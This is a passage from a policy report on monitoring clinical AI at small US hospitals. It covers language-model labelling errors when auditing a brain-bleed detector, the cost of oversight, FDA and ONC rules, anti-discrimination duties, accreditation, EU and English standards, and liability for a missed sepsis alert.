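Two radiologists also read 1,726 of the reports, mostly ones where the detector and the language models disagreed. They found 14% too ambiguous or incomplete to classify. Among the rest, the best open-source model correctly classified 85% of the reports that described a bleed and 72% of those that didn't. The language models often mistook scalp bruising for bleeding inside the skull. The researchers had no record of how many scans the detector had failed to process, so the method would have missed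 the kind of fault that Mayo Clinic found by counting how often its algorithms ran.

Rohren and colleagues got much better results from ChatGPT-4 Turbo. Every report it classified as describing a bleed did describe one, and only 1.2% of the reports it classified as negative described a bleed. They had developed their instructions on a set of reports beforehand and checked randomly chosen cases, which are easier than disputed ones. Both studies used language models that are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But a better model can't determine what a radiologist meant by "no change" if the report doesn't mention what was there before.

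Even a small rate of labeling errors can badly distort the results when a condition is rare, an issue that *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) addresses. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed. The detector catches 45 of them, a sensitivity of 90%, and wrongly flags 5% of the other scans. The language model labels about 98% of the scans correctly, identifying all 50 bleeds but also labeling 19 of the other 950 scans as bleeds. The detector flagged about one of those 19, so it appears to have caught 46 of 69 bleeds, a sensitivity of 67%.

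The simplest safeguard is for a person to read the reports behind the 23 apparent misses. That would take perhaps an hour and would show that 18 of them described no bleed. Testing the language model beforehand gives only limited protection. Chavoshi, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 100 cases labelled by senior radiologists and applied it to a year's reports from a commercial bleed detector, 52,719 in total. A language model that made no mistakes on 100 cases could still have a true error rate as high as 3%, more than enough to cause the distortion in the example.

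Reading the disagreements doesn't reveal bleeds that both the AI and the radiologist missed. The radiologists in Flanders's study could see the detector's results while they wrote their reports, as they can in ordinary practice. Suppose a detector misses ten bleeds and the radiologists catch eight of them, so the monitor counts eight misses. A year later, the radiologists trust the detector more and catch only five of another ten it misses. The monitor now counts five misses, and the detector appears to have improved. To find bleeds that both missed, a second radiologist would have to reread some scans without seeing the AI's result or the first report.

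Language models can also search patients' records, which would help with the chart reviews a sepsis model requires. Duke's Scout searches the EHR to answer questions about a patient and shows where it found the information. In a randomized trial across seven uses, it cut the time staff spent on EHR tasks by 40%, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, and Duke is licensing it to other health systems. Duke built Scout for patient care, but a quality nurse could use a similar tool to look for missed sepsis cases. If the same saving applied, the five or six hours of monthly chart review suggested earlier would fall to a little over three. The nurse would still have to check some of the answers, as with the AI system in the San Diego trial.

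Checking AI-written text takes even more reading. To validate its AI-written handover summaries for intensive care, Duke had two physicians review 8,924 outputs, which would take about 150 hours at one minute per output. The summaries scored 98.4% on fact checks. A small hospital could have a second language model grade every summary and ask a nurse to check 20 of the grades each month. The nurse should include some summaries that the grader passed, because errors it missed could reach patients. The hospital could also test the grader by adding a few summaries with an allergy deliberately removed, to see whether it detects the omission.

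Experts interviewed for the Scientific American article also suggested using AI to monitor AI, with a human specialist watching both. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, wasn't convinced that this would save labor and asked, "How many more people are we going to need?"

### The price of oversight

Brian Anderson gave the example of a hospital that spent millions of dollars a year on oversight. If it spent $2 million a year on five models, oversight would cost $400,000 per model. Anderson didn't name the hospital or explain what the money paid for, so the example isn't much use for planning.

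Stanford provides a firmer figure. Shah told Scientific American that auditing two models for fairness and reliability took 115 hours, or about 58 hours per model. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is less than $6,000 each. This covers a single audit by experienced people and excludes continuous monitoring and fixing any problems. The work was also spread over eight to ten months, although one full-time person could work 115 hours in less than three weeks. A small hospital that asked a larger one for an audit might therefore wait most of a year for the results.

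The quality nurse's monthly routine described earlier would take very roughly 100 to 130 hours a year for one sepsis model, so the labor probably costs thousands of dollars a year. AHA's *Closing the Digital Divide*, a Microsoft-sponsored e-book for rural hospitals, recommends revalidating all AI tools every year. For a hospital with five tools, that would take about 290 hours a year at Stanford's rate, or seven weeks of full-time work. The e-book's published list of recommendations doesn't specify who would do the revalidation.

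A small hospital can't easily afford to hire an analyst to monitor its AI models. Suppose it has $25 million in annual revenue and a 1% margin, which is better than average for rural providers. Its surplus is $250,000, and an analyst who costs $150,000 with benefits would take 60% of it. If 20 hospitals shared the analyst, each would pay $7,500 and get about 90 hours a year. That is enough for one audit of the kind Stanford did, plus two or three hours a month to review alert counts and answer questions.

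States could pay for shared analysts with money from the $50 billion Rural Health Transformation Program, if its rules allow it. Companies have been proposing other uses. The Cicero Institute (2026), a policy group, summarizes their proposals, which include Google's plans for cybersecurity and an AI platform to help rural residents find care, and a remote patient monitoring system from a company called Harbor. These tools may well be useful, but they would give small hospitals more software to oversee.

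One analyst for every 20 critical access hospitals would mean about 65 analysts nationwide. At $150,000 each, they would cost just under $10 million a year. Over five years that is about $50 million, or 0.1% of the program's budget. The analysts would also need permission to see each hospital's data and someone to build the first reports. With several different EHRs among 20 hospitals, that could easily take most of the first year.

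## Which duties laws and accreditors place on vendors and hospitals

No federal rule seems to require anyone to measure a clinical model's accuracy at the hospital that uses it, so a hospital can choose not to monitor its models at all. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before sale, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC) certifies EHR software, and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) influences hospitals through its conditions for taking part in Medicare. The paper identifies four gaps in this system, including weak surveillance after a product is on sale and unequal capacity among hospitals to oversee AI.

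Suppose the 25-bed hospital uses both its sepsis model and an FDA-cleared product that marks possible bleeding on head scans. The table shows who has which duties for each.

| Step | Sepsis model in the EHR | Brain-bleed detector |
|---|---|---|
| Review before sale | Often nobody, in practice | FDA |
| Telling users how it was built and tested | EHR vendor, under a rule ONC wants to repeal | Manufacturer, in the labeling |
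| Measuring accuracy at this hospital | Nobody has a specific duty | Nobody has a specific duty |
| Reporting a death it may have contributed to | Hospital and vendor, if the model is a device | Hospital and manufacturer |
| Approving a major new version | Often nobody outside the vendor | FDA |
| Looking for discrimination | Hospital | Hospital |
| Checking that the company complies | ONC's certifiers, for the information shown to users | FDA, through inspections |

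### When decision support is a medical device

Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinical decisions escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines.
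3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and doesn't direct it.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The brain-bleed detector fails the first criterion, so it is a device. The sepsis model reads charts instead of images, but FDA also considers it a device. The devices listed in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a set of slides from March 2026 (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), include software that detects a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a professional. Such software fails the third criterion because it gives a specific diagnosis, and the fourth because the decision is urgent.

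The FDA reasons that people rely more on a machine when they have no time to consider other evidence. The pathology experiment described earlier only partly supports this, because a time limit made the experts' mistakes larger but no more frequent.

FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. It now won't enforce the device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, as long as only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, FDA would not enforce those rules against a model that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same model predicted the risk over the next 24 hours, FDA would still regulate it. Models that predict readmissions are harder to classify. They look more like the first example, but FDA also counts a model that predicts heart failure hospitalization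 as a device.

FDA's commissioner described the revision as cutting unnecessary regulation. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision kept many existing policies and was not a fundamental shift toward deregulation. That seems right for sepsis alerts, since the revision still lists them as devices, as the 2022 guidance did.

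Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model without FDA reviewing it, and Epic doesn't seem to have announced a clearance for the second. FDA's guidance isn't binding, so a vendor that disagrees with it breaks no law unless FDA or a court finds that its software is a device. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen write in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, a commentary in *JAMA*, that FDA has chosen to focus its enforcement on automated AI with no physician involved and would need a much larger budget to reach all AI used in health care.

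The rules for generative tools are even less settled. FDA would not enforce the device rules against software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed summary with a diagnosis, but would regulate the software if it also read the scan. The American Hospital Association sent FDA recommendations on "potential regulatory frameworks" for generative devices in October 2026, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026), so FDA was apparently still deciding how to regulate them.

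### Reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions

A device manufacturer must tell FDA within 30 days of learning that its product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. Hospitals, including critical access hospitals, have ten working days to report such a death to FDA and the manufacturer, and such an injury to the manufacturer. They can choose whether to report malfunctions that hurt nobody.

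These rules work better for a pump that stops than for a model that becomes less accurate. Suppose the brain-bleed detector catches 90% of bleeds when it works as specified, and the hospital sees 20 bleeds a year, so about two misses a year are normal. If a new scanner lowers the detector's sensitivity to 70%, it will miss about six, and the radiologist will probably catch most of them. No single miss is clearly a malfunction, because some misses are expected even at 90%. The hospital has no duty to report the misses that the radiologist caught, and the manufacturer can't report misses it doesn't hear about.

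The hospital would first have to know that FDA considers the sepsis model's alert a device. The quality nurse who receives a report headed "delay in treatment" is unlikely to know that, or to suspect the software within ten working days.

FDA publishes the reports it receives in its MAUDE database. *More than algorithms* (Lyell et al., 2023) examined 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events, which fits the evidence that models often fail because of broken inputs. The way people used the device caused 7% of the events, but those were about four times as likely to involve harm. These percentages cover only reported events, and a dead data feed is easier to recognize than a gradual loss of accuracy.

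Many reports don't contain enough detail to identify an AI fault. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues read 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged that AI might have played a part in 108 (25%), and 148 (34%) had too little information to tell. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues examined reports on roughly 950 devices authorized between 2010 and 2023 and concluded that the reporting system was insufficient for judging their safety. MAUDE also doesn't record how often hospitals use each product, so a reader can't tell whether ten reports about a detector came from a thousand scans or a million.

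### Changes approved in advance

The manufacturer of a cleared device normally has to go back to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get certain changes approved in advance. The plan describes each change, the method for developing and testing it, and its likely benefits and risks.

A plan for the brain-bleed detector might allow the manufacturer to retrain the software on images from new scanners and release the new version without another application, provided that it still catches at least 90% of bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. This lets the manufacturer correct a fault more quickly, and FDA sees the pass mark before the retrained version is tested.

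A new version can pass the test and still perform poorly at one hospital, because the test scans come from elsewhere. The detector that produced many false alarms on Philips scanners was also a commercial product. A hospital therefore has to know when the version changes and check its own alerts afterward. An EHR vendor that treats its sepsis model as outside FDA's rules doesn't need a plan or an application to release a new version.

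FDA has recognized that testing AI devices before sale isn't enough. Palmieri and colleagues report that in late September 2025 it asked the public for practical ways to measure how these devices perform in real use, including "strategies for identifying and managing performance drift". A request for comment creates no duties. If FDA later required manufacturers to monitor inputs and outputs at every customer's hospital, small hospitals would benefit most. But the requirement would cover the sepsis model only if FDA also enforced its view that sepsis alerts are devices.

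### Model cards in the EHR

ONC's rules cover the sepsis model whether or not it is a device. EHR vendors seek ONC certification because hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programs, and certified products support care at more than 96% of hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*. ONC's HTI-1 rule added requirements for predictive models. It covers software that learns relationships from training data and then produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Vendors don't have to supply such models, but those that do must give users information about them.

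The HTI-1 rule gave vendors until the end of 2024 to provide information about their models, often called a model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists entries including the model's output, its intended use, the uses it isn't suitable for, and descriptions of its training and test data. The rule also calls for performance figures and an account of how the developer monitors the model. Vendors can mark some entries as unavailable, including the model's performance on local data.

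The quality nurse at the 25-bed hospital could use a card without being able to query a database.

| Entry on the card | What the nurse could do with it |
|---|---|
| Unsuitable uses | Check that alerts aren't switched on for those patients, such as children |
| Training and test data | Ask whether any patients came from small or rural hospitals |
| Performance in testing | Use the sensitivity, if given, as a starting figure for the switch-off rule |
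| Developer's monitoring | Ask for the latest results and whether they include this hospital |
| Performance on local data | If it is marked unavailable, tell managers that nobody has measured it |

This would take an afternoon and might produce some useful questions for the vendor. It wouldn't reveal a wrong figure, because the developer supplies the numbers and ONC's certifiers check that the EHR shows the information, not that the model is as accurate as stated. A card for Epic's first sepsis model could have shown an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and the nurse would have had no reason to expect the 0.63 found at Michigan.

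ONC has proposed dropping the requirement in a rule called HTI-5. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the rule would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven, and one revision would "fully remove" the model cards. That web page still described HTI-5 as a proposal in late August 2026. If ONC adopts it unchanged, the requirement would end on the day the final rule takes effect, according to ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, while several other criteria would last until at least January 2027.

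ONC proposed to end the model card requirement partly because the cards lack demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. Nobody seems to have shown that cards improve care, and busy nurses probably seldom open them, but the requirement had been in force for only about a year when ONC made the proposal. Cards may also be more useful to people who buy or check models than to clinicians at the bedside. In a letter about the proposal, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels. Like a nutrition label, a card can't show whether the product has deteriorated, so hospitals can't use it to learn that a model's performance has declined.

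The proposal would also remove the related risk-management requirements. HTI-1 requires vendors to publish summaries of how they manage their models' risks, and Epic's summary is one of the few public sources on how often it evaluates its own models. Vendors could still publish these summaries voluntarily, but a hospital without analysts would no longer be entitled to expect them.

### The hospital's duty to look for discrimination

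The clearest federal duty on hospitals themselves comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. Under a 2024 rule, hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their "patient care decision support tools" use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one that does. Both duties began in May 2025 and cover any tool that supports clinical decisions, from a paper chart to an AI model, whether or not FDA has reviewed it.

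A sepsis model that uses age is therefore covered. The 25-bed hospital should have it on a list, find out how age affects the score, and ask the vendor whether the model misses more cases in some age groups than in others. The hospital could hardly answer that question from its own patients, because perhaps four of its 21 sepsis cases a year would be in people under 50, and the model might miss three of those four by chance.

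When the federal health department judges whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable, it considers the hospital's size and resources, whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended, and what information the developer supplied. A small hospital that kept a list, read the model cards and wrote to its vendors might well satisfy the rule. If ONC removes the model cards, the hospital will have to request the same information from each vendor, which may refuse.

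Hospitals that meet the duty to identify tools by their inputs can also miss biased ones. Conteh and colleagues describe a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that selected patients for extra care. Black patients made up 17.7% of those it selected, and correcting the bias would have raised this to 46.5%. The algorithm didn't use race but predicted health costs, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally ill. Section 1557 would still prohibit using the algorithm in a discriminatory way, but a hospital that searched its tools for race as an input wouldn't have found it.

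The department's civil rights office enforces the rule and relies heavily on complaints. To file one, a patient whose sepsis a model missed would have to know that the model existed and suspect that it worked less well for people like them.

### The Joint Commission's guidance and certificate

The Joint Commission, the largest US hospital accreditor, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* with CHAI in September 2025. The guidance has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. It recommends that hospitals regularly test their AI tools locally, check the quality of the data, build a dashboard and report continuing errors to the vendor.

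The guidance makes allowances for small hospitals. Monitoring should be "scaled to your setting", and an existing quality or safety committee can oversee it. The person in charge should have suitable technology expertise, "ideally in AI if available". A hospital can also have a vendor or another outside company do the monitoring, as long as the two agree on their responsibilities when they sign the contract. The 25-bed hospital could put its quality nurse in charge, add the sepsis model to the quality committee's agenda and ask its vendor for a monthly report. The vendor can refuse to provide the report, and a hospital that signed its contract years ago has little leverage.

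The guidance advises hospitals to check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than those that "simply help with administrative or documentation tasks". This simplification is sensible for appointment scheduling but risky for discharge summaries, which are also documentation. If an AI tool leaves a penicillin allergy out of a summary, the next doctor may prescribe penicillin.

In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate based on the guidance. Organizations it doesn't accredit can also apply, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. The program doesn't validate individual products, so a hospital could hold the certificate while its lactate feed was broken. A few days before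 the launch, CHAI released playbooks to help applicants. The playbooks set baseline controls that each organization interprets for its own circumstances, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

Joint Commission leaders told Healthcare Dive that the certificate should work for everyone from major health systems to small rural clinics (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*). In July 2026, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) became the first health system to earn it. Hackensack Meridian is a large network in New Jersey, which has no critical access hospitals.

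In December 2026 the American College of Radiology announced an accreditation program that will examine how imaging facilities govern, install and monitor AI. The program will start with ten pilot sites in 2027, according to *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (Jeffries, 2026). It could eventually cover the 25-bed hospital's brain-bleed detector, but not its sepsis model.

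### How far accreditation reaches

The Joint Commission hasn't made its AI guidance a condition of accreditation. Even if it did, most critical access hospitals would be unaffected, because the Joint Commission accredits about 30% of them, according to its undated *Critical Access Hospital Accreditation Fact Sheet*. There were 1,388 critical access hospitals in July 2026, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Critical Access Hospitals (CAHs)*, so the Joint Commission probably accredits around 420.

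According to the same fact sheet, the Joint Commission accounts for about 70% of all accredited critical access hospitals. That implies roughly 600 are accredited and nearly 800 are not. State inspectors visit the unaccredited hospitals to check that they meet Medicare's conditions, which require a quality improvement program but don't mention AI models. Only CMS could require monitoring at all 1,388 critical access hospitals.

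An existing requirement might be more useful. Every critical access hospital must have a quality assurance arrangement with another hospital in its network, a quality improvement organization or another qualified body, such as an accreditor. These arrangements exist so that someone outside a small hospital looks at its care. A hospital could ask its partner to review the sepsis model too, for example by checking the missed cases every quarter. The partner would need access to the stored scores, but the two organizations would already have an agreement and staff who know each other.

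### Thousands of hospitals repeating the same work

Palmieri and colleagues question whether thousands of organizations should each do all the work in the Joint Commission's guidance. They point out that state agencies license doctors, so hospitals don't examine every new doctor's competence from scratch, but no such agency exists for AI. They expect a small hospital to buy its models off the shelf and trust the vendor's assurances, and suggest the guidance may be merely "aspirational" for many hospitals.

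If the roughly 650 critical access hospitals with predictive models each audited one model, and each audit took 58 hours as at Stanford, the total would be about 38,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 19 people. Much of that work would be duplicated, because many hospitals would be testing the same few products. Hospitals would have to repeat the audits when vendors released new versions.

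As with doctors' licenses, a single body could establish which definition of sepsis a model uses, whether antibiotic orders raise the score and how sensitivity changes with the threshold. But hospitals would still have to check whether the model receives the right data and whether nurses respond to its alerts, just as they review a licensed doctor's work after hiring. One national evaluation could reduce the local work to something like the quality nurse's monthly routine. CHAI's planned assurance laboratories might have done that evaluation, but CHAI dropped the plan, and Palmieri and colleagues report that the Trump administration opposes a network of such laboratories.

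### Duties in the European Union and England

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between the company that supplies a system (the provider) and the organization that uses it (the deployer). The Act classifies most AI medical devices that need an outside body's approval as "high-risk". That would include the brain-bleed detector and almost certainly the sepsis model, because European device law covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

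A provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyze data on its performance throughout its life and report serious incidents to the authorities. A hospital that deploys one must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- monitor the system according to the provider's instructions
- make sure that any input data under its control is relevant and representative for the system's purpose
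- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them
- stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities if it may present a serious risk.

If a laboratory changed its units, as in the earlier example, the third duty would arguably make the hospital responsible for the effect on the model. The fourth would help the quality nurse find out why a patient had no alert, because the scores would still exist. The Act doesn't exempt small hospitals from these duties, even if they have no competent people to appoint.

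Hospitals don't yet have to comply with the EU AI Act's rules for AI in medical devices. The Act came into force in August 2024 and originally set August 2027 as the date these rules would apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028.

In England, a standard called DCB0160 requires organizations that install health software in the National Health Service to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in managing clinical risk. The officer oversees a log of possible hazards and approves a written argument that the software is safe enough to use. A companion standard, DCB0129, places similar duties on the manufacturer, which must appoint its own safety officer.

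For a sepsis model, one line in the hazard log might read "laboratory changes its units", followed by the likely harm, the safeguard and the person responsible. The safeguard could be a rule that the laboratory manager calls the safety officer before installing a new analyzer. Staff can write this line without calculating an AUROC. The log covers only hazards that somebody has thought of, and it wouldn't reveal a gradual loss of accuracy. But a small American hospital could copy this approach without hiring an analyst, and several hospitals could share one safety officer.

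### Liability when nobody could look

Suppose the laboratory at the 25-bed hospital changes its units of measurement, and the model then reads a sepsis patient's dangerously high lactate as low. No alert appears, and the patient dies. If the family sues, in most American malpractice cases they would have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the death.

A court would judge the nurse and doctor on whether they should have recognized sepsis themselves. A missing alert is a poor defense if the patient was plainly ill, because clinicians are supposed to use their own judgment. According to Palmieri and colleagues, a doctor could cite the Joint Commission's guidance to argue that the hospital was responsible for the model. Courts can use even voluntary guidance from respected bodies to decide what reasonable care involves.

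The hospital is in a difficult position because it chose to rely on the alert, changed the analyzer, and never checked the model. It could argue that it had nobody able to check it, and Palmieri's team expects that courts may consider limited resources. But some of the guidance takes few resources to follow, so a jury might forgive a hospital for not measuring sensitivity and still blame it for not telling the vendor about the new analyzer. Many small rural hospitals belong to counties or public hospital districts, and state law often limits what a family can recover from a public body.

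The vendor could argue that it left validation to the customer, and its contract may protect it from paying the hospital's losses. The contract doesn't bind the patient's family, who could sue the vendor directly. The family would have to persuade a court to treat the model as a defective product, and American courts haven't settled when software counts as a product. The vendor would also argue that the model worked correctly on the data it received.

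To win against either, the family would need the patient's scores, the inputs behind them and the model version running that night. The quality nurse would have needed the same records to find the fault before the patient died. If the EHR has deleted them, the family may never learn that the model was involved, and the case will probably depend on whether the nurse and doctor acted quickly enough.
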